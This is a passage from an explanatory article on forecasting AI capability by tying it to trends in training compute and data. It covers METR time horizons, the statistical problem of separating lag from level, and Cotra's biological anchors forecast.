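# Anchoring AI capability forecasts to compute and data trends

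## What it means to anchor a capability forecast

Anchoring a forecast of AI capability means tying it to a measurable input, most often the computation that developers use to train their models. The forecaster assumes that capability rises with the input, estimates how much it rises for a given increase, and projects the input forward to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability. This approach is appealing partly because intelligence has no natural unit, whereas chips, dollars and arithmetic operations can be counted and have long records. Outsiders can also see some of the computing power of 2028 being built, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development.

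Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it at about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so two OOM are a factor of 100. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is 3.2 OOM.

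If an ordinary chart of training compute showed Grok 4 as a bar the height of a person, GPT-3's bar would be one millimetre high. Forecasters therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. Growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Multiplying the whole series by a constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, and delaying the series moves it to the right.

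A forecast also needs a numerical measure of capability, and two are common. One is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it then fits an S-shaped curve relating the probability of success to that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks a regular employee's knowledge of the project.

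The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters take their logarithm. They don't need to do this for the ECI because its top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

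### A worked example

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table of horizons ranging from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A forecaster might want to know when the horizon will reach a working month, about 167 hours or 10,000 minutes.

Between those two models, the horizon grew by a factor of 91, or 1.96 OOM, in 2.7 years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, grows by a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 OOM, which is about 1.9 OOM over the same period. Each OOM of compute therefore corresponded to 1.04 OOM of horizon. Going from 320 minutes to 10,000 requires another 1.49 OOM of horizon, which takes 1.44 OOM of compute at the same ratio. At 0.7 OOM a year, that takes a little over two years, so the forecast date is December 2027.

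The date is uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the same calculation gives September 2028 for the low end and March 2027 for the high end. The date also depends on where the trend starts. A line through these two models has the horizon doubling every 151 days, while METR's fit gives 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, the horizon reaches a working month in February 2027. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after it had published these values. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is ten times that.

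The compute figure cancels out of this calculation, because the 0.7 is used once to convert years into OOM and again to convert OOM back into years. A forecaster who ignored compute and plotted the horizon against the calendar would also have arrived at December 2027. Anchoring changes the answer only when growth in the input is expected to speed up or slow down. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach about nine months, beyond which they stop making economic sense, around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If compute growth fell by a third at the start of 2027, the anchored forecast would slip to June 2028, while the calendar forecast would stay at December 2027. Preferring the anchored forecast means betting that compute, rather than the passage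 of time, has been driving the horizon.

### The alignment equation

The example is a special case of a general relation:

y(t) = a + b · x(t − lag)

Here y(t) is capability at time t, either the logarithm of the time horizon or an index score such as the ECI. The reference series is the measured input to which the forecaster ties capability, and x is the base-10 logarithm of that input, so a rise of 1 in x is a tenfold increase in the input, or one OOM. With these terms defined, three unknowns remain.

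The slope b is the capability gained per OOM of input, 1.04 in the example. The level offset a sets how high the capability curve sits for a given input. Its raw value means little because it depends on units (counting horizons in hours instead of minutes lowers a by 1.78 without changing any forecast), but changes in a matter because they can reflect algorithmic progress. If developers get the same performance from a tenth of the compute, a rises by b, and further progress of that kind keeps changing a. The lag is the time by which capability trails the input, for instance because a laboratory needs months to turn a finished training run into a product. The example used a lag of zero, but the two data points could not support that choice, since a longer lag and a lower offset shift the line identically when the input grows at a constant rate.

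The forecaster also has to choose what x measures, and the choice can change b greatly. The example used the trend in the largest training runs at each date, regardless of developer. Another option is each model's own training compute. Epoch AI estimates this at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.3 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of February 2025, a difference of only 0.2 OOM. In METR's table, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 60 between the two models. That gives a b of about 6, compared with 0.9 for the same pair on the frontier trend. The figure of 6 includes the effects of everything besides run size that improved over the two years, and it rests on a compute difference much smaller than the error in the estimates.

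### What forecasters use a reference series for

The oldest use of anchoring is to estimate when a requirement gap will close. The gap is the distance, in orders of magnitude (OOM), between the compute used to train a current system and the compute a target capability would need. Suppose a forecaster estimates that the capability needs 10^30 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the gap is 3.3 OOM. If training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, the gap closes in 4.7 years, in March 2030. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 4x to 6x a year, gives dates from late 2029 to about the end of 2030. The requirement is the hard part of the forecast because nobody has measured it, and an error of one OOM in it shifts the date by 17 months in either direction.

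A forecaster can also ignore absolute levels and convert growth in the input into growth in capability, which requires only b. Dividing 14 ECI points a year by 0.7 OOM a year gives 20 points per OOM of training compute, so if compute growth fell to 0.5 OOM a year, the index would rise by 10 points a year. This works only if b stays constant. For models without the reasoning step, Epoch AI finds a rise of 6 points a year, which on the same compute trend would be about 9 points per OOM. A forecaster who had estimated b from those models would have expected less than half the growth that followed.

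The last use is to measure a lag for its own sake. Here the reference series may be another group of models, and a and b aren't needed because both curves are on the same scale. In cybersecurity, for example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best model in that field whose weights anyone can download, scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. At 0.7 OOM a year, frontier compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 in that time. GLM-5.3's developers may have made up for a larger compute shortfall by other means, so the lag doesn't show that the model had 2.5 times less compute behind it.

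### The available series and their growth rates

All the rates below are from Epoch AI. The last column shows how long each series takes to grow by one OOM at that rate.

| Reference series | Growth per year | OOM per year | Years per OOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Training compute, all notable models, since 2010 | 4.7x | 0.67 | 1.5 |
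| Training data, language models | 3.7x | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5x | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4x | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3x | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Training compute has the longest record and the most explicit method. Epoch AI uses the developer's published figure where there is one. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it prefers to count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. For a language model, this is 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP; the database entry is 3.8 × 10^25. The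 other main method estimates compute from the hardware used and how long it ran. OpenAI wrote that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% utilization, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

When both methods fail, a model's compute can be roughly estimated by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two, so anyone fitting b has to exclude them first.

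Epoch AI sorts its training compute estimates into classes with 90% bounds of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the widest class because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Its upper bound, 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the central estimate for Grok 4. Errors in single models partly cancel in a trend fitted to many of them, so the growth rate can be narrowed to 4x to 6x per year. But if a forecaster sets the level offset from one model, that model's full error carries into the forecast. For GPT-4, an error of 1.5 OOM equals two years of compute growth.

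Growth rates also depend on which models go into the fit. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4x a year in its headline and 4.7x in its regression table, with an interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. Its analysis of data up to May 2024, the source of the often-quoted "4-5x", found 9.5x for notable language models since 2017, because language models were still catching up with the largest systems in other fields. For frontier models after 2018, it found 4.2x, or 3.3x with the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included. According to the same analysis, a forecaster working just before GPT-3 would have found 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Over five years, those rates give 2.5 and 4.2 OOM. The actual increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, in just over five years, was 3.2 OOM.

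Training compute depends partly on the number of training tokens, so the compute and data trends are not independent evidence. Epoch AI counts tens of trillions of words in the datasets of the largest models and about ten times as many in the largest public collections, before filtering. If datasets grew 3.7x a year, developers who used only public text would need all the text in those collections in under two years.

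The training cost estimate comes from spreading the price of the computing cluster over the time that the training run occupies it. Epoch AI's figures show that chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. As a rough check, multiplying the 3.5x annual growth in cost by 1.49 gives 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in compute. But revisions have changed the cost estimate a lot. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) put cost growth at 2.4x a year, which would mean 2.6 years per OOM instead of 1.8.

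Total research compute covers a laboratory's experiments and failed attempts as well as its final training runs. It is arguably the better anchor, because new methods come from the experiments, but outsiders have little data on it. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's total compute at the end of 2025 was between about 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick). The range is wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. This uncertainty amounts to 0.4 OOM, and the estimate still includes compute for serving users as well as for research. Epoch AI found enough data to separate the two in the spending of three companies, and for Anthropic it had to rely on press reports.

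Total compute spending is easier to track. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending is growing faster than the world's supply of new AI computing power. This has been possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as total chip production. If training compute then grew 2.5x a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, the 1.44 OOM in the worked example would take 3.6 years instead of two.

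## Why two smooth trends do not fix a unique alignment

If compute growth slows, capability growth should slow too, but only after the lag has passed. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore needs to know how long the lag is. If compute has grown at a constant rate, the forecaster can't estimate the lag from past data, even with more data of the same kind.

The algebra is short. Suppose the logarithm of compute has risen in a straight line, at g OOM a year:

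x(t) = x₀ + g · t

Putting this into the alignment equation, y(t) = a + b · x(t − lag), gives

y(t) = (a + b · x₀ − b · g · lag) + b · g · t

This is a straight line in t, so it has only an intercept and a slope. The forecaster can measure both from the capability data, and x₀ and g from the compute data. Dividing the slope by g gives b. Only the intercept is left to determine two unknowns, a and the lag, and the forecaster can use it to calculate only a − b · g · lag.

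Adding a year to the lag lowers the capability line by b · g, and raising the level a by the same amount restores it. With g = 0.7 and b = 1, a 0.7 OOM increase in a exactly offsets each extra year of lag. A forecaster who assumes no lag therefore draws the same line through the same points as one who assumes a three-year lag and a level 2.1 OOM higher.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data would pin it down to one value. Here b is identified, and so is the combination a − b · g · lag, but a and the lag are not. Even b is identified only because the derivation holds a constant. If algorithmic progress raises a by h every year, the capability line has a slope of b · g + h, and the two trends don't show how much of that slope belongs to each term. (Efficiency estimates have a similar weakness: compute budgets have grown exponentially with time, so what looks like progress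 over time may largely reflect compute, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).)

### Equal fits, different forecasts

Every combination of level and lag that fits the past gives the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate, but the forecasts diverge when that rate changes.

Suppose compute growth falls from 0.7 to 0.3 OOM a year at the start of 2028. The size of the drop is only illustrative, but the date is realistic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects compute from press reports of OpenAI's spending forecasts, and growth in that projection slows from about 2028.

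The table starts in December 2027, when the time horizon reaches a working month in the previous section's worked example, and uses b = 1. It shows how many orders of magnitude (OOM) the horizon then rises above a working month for a forecaster who assumes no lag and for one who assumes a two-year lag.

| Start of year | No lag | Two-year lag | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
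| 2029 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2030 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2031 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2032 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

With the longer lag, models keep improving at the old rate until 2030, because they still reflect the compute growth of 2026 and 2027. They reach a horizon of one working year (1.08 OOM above a working month) in July 2029 with the two-year lag and in August 2031 without it. They reach ten working years in April 2032 and December 2034, respectively. By then the forecasts differ by the full 0.8 OOM, a factor of 6.3, which takes 2.7 years to cover at the slower rate. Neither forecaster could have measured anything before 2028 that would favour one date over the other.

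Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that compute affects capability immediately, though they note that some delay must exist, if only because training takes time. In this example, each year of lag that a forecaster omits makes the predicted dates of distant milestones 16 months too late.

Forecasts can also diverge when no exact trade-off exists. Albini, Mishra and colleagues tested 19 neural forecasting architectures on 11 datasets in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026). Models with nearly the same accuracy often forecast very different paths, and some predicted changes in opposite directions. Those models differed slightly in accuracy, so a longer test might have separated some of them, whereas the two forecasters above would stay tied however long the straight-line record was.

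### The age–period–cohort problem

Sociologists and epidemiologists have struggled with the same algebra for decades. A person's vocabulary, for example, may depend on their age, the calendar year (the period) and their year of birth (the cohort), but age always equals period minus cohort. If the three have straight-line effects with slopes α, π and γ, a researcher can add any number v to α and γ, subtract v from π, and get exactly the same predictions.

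Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that some sums of slopes, such as α + π, are identified even though the separate slopes aren't, just as a − b · g · lag is identified here. Cancer researchers regularly use one such sum, the net drift, which adds the trend across calendar years to the trend across birth years. Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024) explain in *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* that researchers can estimate this sum even though they can't separate the two trends.

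The ambiguity affects only the straight-line parts of the three effects, so the data still determine any bends. A straight-line extrapolation gives the same forecast whichever value of v the researcher picks, which is why the two forecasters above agree until 2028.

Researchers often avoid the ambiguity by leaving out one of the three variables. Fosse and Winship object that this assumes something about the variable's effect, often without saying so. A forecaster who leaves the lag out of the equation likewise sets it to zero. Such choices can decide the result. One team studying whether autism has become more common among newer birth cohorts imposed a constraint to make its model solvable. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* reports a critic's reply that the method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

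### Two kinds of flatness

A reference series can be "too flat" to reveal the lag either because it grows too slowly or because it is too close to a straight line. More data can make up for slow growth, but not for straightness.

Slow growth is the obstacle when the forecaster already knows the level a and the slope b. Each system then gives its own estimate of the lag: its vertical distance below the line for zero lag, divided by b · g. If capability scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of s, averaging over n independent systems gives

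standard error of the lag = s / (b · g · √n)

With a scatter of 0.3 OOM (a factor of two), ten systems and b = 1, the standard error is 0.14 years, or about seven weeks, at g = 0.7. At g = 0.1 it is 0.95 years, because the same vertical scatter covers seven times as much horizontal distance. Adding systems improves the estimate, but matching the precision of the faster series would take 490 systems, 49 times as many.

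When the level is unknown, a straight trend cannot separate lag from level, however steep it is. If compute grew by 7 OOM a year, a 7 OOM change in level could exactly offset an extra year of lag. Only a bend in the series, either gradual curvature or a sudden break, can separate the two.

The profile likelihood is a standard check for telling structural from practical unidentifiability. The analyst fixes the lag at some value, refits the other parameters, records how well the model fits, and repeats this for a range of lags. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* defines a parameter as structurally unidentifiable if the resulting curve is flat and practically unidentifiable if it is shallow but not flat. The threshold for counting a curve as too shallow is partly a matter of choice.

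With ten systems and a known level, moving the lag one year from its best value raises the misfit (chi-squared) by 54 at g = 0.7 but only by 1.1 at g = 0.1. The usual cut-off for a 95% interval is 3.8, so the data at g = 0.1 can't rule out a one-year error in the lag. With an unknown level, the misfit doesn't rise at either growth rate. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* explains that more data may resolve practical unidentifiability, but structural unidentifiability comes from the model itself. Fosse and Winship (2019) make the same point in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, noting that even an infinitely large sample would leave the age, period and cohort slopes undetermined.

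### Reading the lag from a break

When compute growth changes from g₁ to g₂, capability growth should change later, and the time between the two changes is the lag. The evidence for the lag can be weak, though.

Suppose a forecaster's assumed lag is wrong by e years. The forecaster has fitted the level to data from before the break, so the error doesn't show there. The predicted bend then comes e years too early or too late. During those years, one line is still rising at b · g₁ while the other is already rising at b · g₂, so they move apart by b · (g₁ − g₂) each year. Once both have bent they are parallel again, and a permanent step remains between them:

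step = b · (g₁ − g₂) · e

For the two forecasters in the example, whose lags differ by two years, this gives 1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 OOM. A half-year error gives only 0.2 OOM, less than the scatter of a single system.

To detect the step, the forecaster can compare the average error of n systems from before the break with that of n systems released after both lines have bent. The difference between the averages has a standard error of s · √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a step that is 2.8 standard errors high, so the forecaster needs

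n = 2 · (2.8 · s / step)²

With s = 0.3 and a step of 0.2, this requires about 36 systems on each side. A one-year error would require 9 on each side, and a three-month error would require 142.

These numbers are optimistic. They hold only if the forecaster already knows the slopes on both sides of the break. Estimating a separate slope on each side from the same data would take roughly four times as many systems. The numbers also depend on the systems deviating from the trend independently, which seems unlikely for successive models from one developer. Finally, the break must already have happened, because a slowdown in 2028 would reveal the lag only during the years that the forecaster wanted to predict.

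A gradual bend works the same way. If b = 1 and compute growth falls by 0.1 OOM per year each year, an extra year of lag would make capability growth at any given date 0.1 OOM per year higher, which is a small difference to detect in noisy data.

Astronomers solve almost the same equation when they measure delays between images of a quasar, the very bright core of a distant galaxy. A galaxy cluster in front of the quasar can bend its light into several images. The light of each image travels a different distance, so the same changes in brightness appear later in one image than in another. The images also differ by an offset in magnitude, the logarithmic scale on which astronomers measure brightness. The delay corresponds to the lag, and the magnitude offset corresponds to a.

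In *A Time Delay for the Largest Gravitationally Lensed Quasar*, Fohlmeister, Kochanek and colleagues followed one such quasar for 1,000 days between 2003 and 2006. In the first and third observing seasons, one image dimmed to a minimum and a second did the same about 40 days later. Matching the two brightness curves gave delays of 31 and 40 days. In the middle season neither curve had a distinct feature, and the same method found no clear best delay. A fuller analysis of all three seasons gave a delay of 38.4 ± 2 days.

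The offset also changed, falling from 0.44 magnitudes in the first season to 0.29 in the second. The astronomers attribute this to microlensing, the extra magnification by individual stars or other small objects along the light's path. They could still measure the delay because they allowed the offset to change and the dips were sharp enough to stand out. A forecaster whose *a* drifts with algorithmic progress would need a similarly sharp break in compute growth.

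In economics, *SVARs with breaks* (2024) treats breaks, meaning changes in a model's parameters, as information that can solve or reduce an identification problem. For AI, a break in capability growth, such as the 2024 speed-up, isn't enough to determine the lag. The forecaster also has to find the change in the input that caused the break, because otherwise it could equally reflect a change in b or faster growth in a.

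### Levels, model families and priors

Without a usable break, a forecaster has to get the missing information from outside the two trends. They can fix the level, for instance from a model whose compute and capability are both known. Any error in that model's compute estimate carries over to the lag. At g = 0.7, even Epoch AI's best class of estimates leaves the lag uncertain by about 8 months in either direction. Where developers publish the dates when they finished training a model and released it, a forecaster can measure part of the lag directly.

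Another way to estimate b is to compare models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Since a is the same for these models, differences in their capability reflect compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues made this comparison within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated b at 0.454, compared with 1.04 from the frontier trend in the worked example. If the lower value also holds for frontier models, compute accounted for 0.32 OOM of the horizon's 0.73 OOM annual growth, and an increase in a accounted for the rest.

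A model family also shows how much capability a given amount of compute produces with one set of methods, which the forecaster needs to fix the level. But that level may not apply to another developer's models. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a separate level for each combination of family and benchmark, with one shared slope, and they caution that two families are limited evidence.

The forecaster can also put a prior on the lag, which is a probability distribution that expresses what seems plausible before looking at the data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites the statistician Philip Dawid's formal definition of identifiability from 1979. Under this definition, once the identified part of the model is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge of the rest. If the forecaster has a prior on the lag and no opinion about the level, the data therefore leave the prior on the lag unchanged.

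If the forecaster has informative priors on both the lag and the level, the data help because they link the two. Suppose the prior on the lag has a standard deviation of half a year, and an independent prior on the level has a standard deviation of 0.35 OOM, which is also equivalent to half a year at 0.7 OOM a year. Once the data have fixed a − b · g · lag, the two priors act like two measurements of the same quantity, and the standard deviation of the lag falls to 0.35 years. Adding more systems does not reduce it further. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) also shows that, in special cases, a prior can fully identify an otherwise unidentified parameter.

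A prior can also be wrong. Before anyone had measured the quasar's delays, theorists predicted them from models of the cluster's mass. Given the short delay that Fohlmeister and colleagues measured, one set of models implied about 15 years between the earliest and latest of the four bright images, while another implied less than three. The measured delay ruled out every published model, because the theorists had left out the gravitational pull of individual galaxies in the cluster.

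Bounds require weaker assumptions than a full prior. Fosse and Winship recommend them for age–period–cohort studies, where a researcher may be willing to say that an effect is positive, or smaller than some limit, without naming a value. A forecaster could assume that the lag is between zero and one year. With b = 1, this confines the level to a range of 0.7 OOM. After the 2028 slowdown, the forecasts span 0.4 OOM, or 16 months at the slower rate. That is precise enough for many purposes, and readers can dispute the bounds because they are stated.

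### When the relation itself may be spurious

So far we have assumed that capability follows compute and questioned only how the two trends align. But two series that rise together can look closely related even when they are unrelated. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the idea of "nonsense correlation" to the statistician Udny Yule in 1926.

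Granger and Newbold (1974) gave the classic demonstration in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test at the 5% level should find a relation between unrelated series about one time in twenty, but it found one in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they used five unrelated walks to explain another walk, the test found a relation 96% of the time.

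The test fails because it treats the errors around the fitted line as independent, whereas in trending series, when one point is above the line, the next usually is too. Fifty such points contain far less information than fifty independent ones. Granger and Newbold therefore advise rerunning the regression on changes from one period to the next. With one unrelated random walk as the explanatory variable, this reduced the rate of false findings to 8%. They also cite a study that related British consumption between 1947 and 1962 to money supply and autonomous expenditure (spending that doesn't depend on current income). The relation disappeared when the regression used changes instead of levels, with the corrected R² falling from 0.99 to −0.03.

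A complete lack of relation between compute and capability is implausible, because larger models outperform smaller ones within the same family. The likelier danger is that a close fit between the trends makes b look better established than it is, since anything else that improved steadily over the same years would fit about as well. Comparing yearly changes in compute and capability is a good test in principle, but if compute grows by 0.7 OOM every year, a regression has no variation in compute growth to match with changes in capability. The forecaster can't use this test to confirm b or find the lag until compute growth has sped up or slowed down.

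## Brain computation as the anchor: the 2020 biological anchors forecast

Before there was a capability trend to align with compute, forecasters estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and asked when computers would perform as many. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, put the brain at about 10^13 operations a second in *Mind Children* (1988), and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power around 2020 and machines to pass as human in conversation by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power. In 2011, his probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI had a mean of 2028.

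By 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator was already faster than Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, and the K computer passed Kurzweil's estimate in 2011, but neither machine was intelligent. Such an estimate suggests what it might take to run a mind. A developer also has to find the program, which for a neural network means training it, and these forecasts did not estimate what that would take.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. TAI is, roughly, AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute.

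### The six anchors

Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain, or even how to define that quantity. Cotra estimated it in six ways and gave each estimate a weight.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. One of her reasons was that models need far more data than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

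The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm performing 10^4 FLOP a second, over 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41 FLOP. (Some later accounts give 10^43 or 10^45.)

Her three neural-network anchors start from the size of the brain and use what researchers know about training networks:

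training FLOP = F · H · K · P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. K · P^α is the number of such stretches that training requires. In a worked example, Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

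For a medium horizon of about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 stretches of experience and a total of 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, and her median was 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a little under one OOM lower. Her short horizon is centred on half a minute and her long one on about a year. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

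The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon, but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million, on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra had doubts about it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so if the anchor were right, a few million dollars should have been enough in 2020 to train a model that learned new video games as quickly as people do, but nobody had trained one.

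| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback in seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback in hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
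| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback in months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The weights are judgements. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon compute requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but wrote that she could see how someone might put the probability at one in three.

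Adding the weights from the top of the table, the three cheapest anchors have 35% and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%. The halfway point therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at a few times 10^34 FLOP. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), put the cost of training a model of this kind at roughly a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. (At the 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Cotra used for 2020, that sum buys 10^35 FLOP.)

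### From the requirement to a date

Cotra expected developers to scale up quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her model assumes that the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. According to Epoch AI's summary, spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years until hardware has improved by about six orders of magnitude. In the same summary, algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

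If the requirement halves every three years, these rates amount to 1.41x a year from spending, 1.32x from prices and 1.26x from algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress, by about 2.35 a year. Spending reaches its ceiling around 2042, and effective compute then grows by only about 1.7x a year.

With these central values, the medium-horizon gap closes in 2046, by a rough calculation. Cotra's full distributions gave a median of 2052, partly because 10% of the probability had no date this century. She rounded this median to 2050. In the model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her aggressive and conservative settings had medians of 2040 and 2090.

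### An offset that nobody fitted

Cotra's forecast has no capability measurements to put into the alignment equation. It has only one point, the amount of compute needed to produce a transformative model, which it estimates from biology. The requirement gap is therefore an assumed offset. Because the model isn't fitted to any past observations, a forecaster could change the offset by five OOM without making the model fit them worse.

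Cotra used the capabilities of existing models only as a loose check on the forecast. She argued that if the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other anchor's. She also noted that, by her estimates, the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong.

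Anyone can repeat the first check with newer models. If algorithms had improved by 3x a year since 2020, a developer using 2020 methods would have needed about 10^29 FLOP to match Grok 4. No model has yet had an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, which rules out most of the lifetime anchor's probability distribution. The short-horizon median is still two orders of magnitude higher, and this test can't assess the rest of the table.

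Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, goes further and argues that AI's progress has ruled out the short horizon too, because models already complete tasks that take people hours and transformative AI evidently needs more than seconds. But METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's is the length of experience that each training signal covers. Her short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that feedback over seconds or minutes teaches a model enough to handle long tasks. Developers have trained language models largely to predict the next token, the shortest feedback there is, and some now have time horizons of many hours. That looks more like evidence for the short horizon than against it, although developers have since added reinforcement learning on longer problems.

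### Converting the gap into years

A gap in effective compute converts into years by the same division as a gap in training compute:

years = gap in OOM / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

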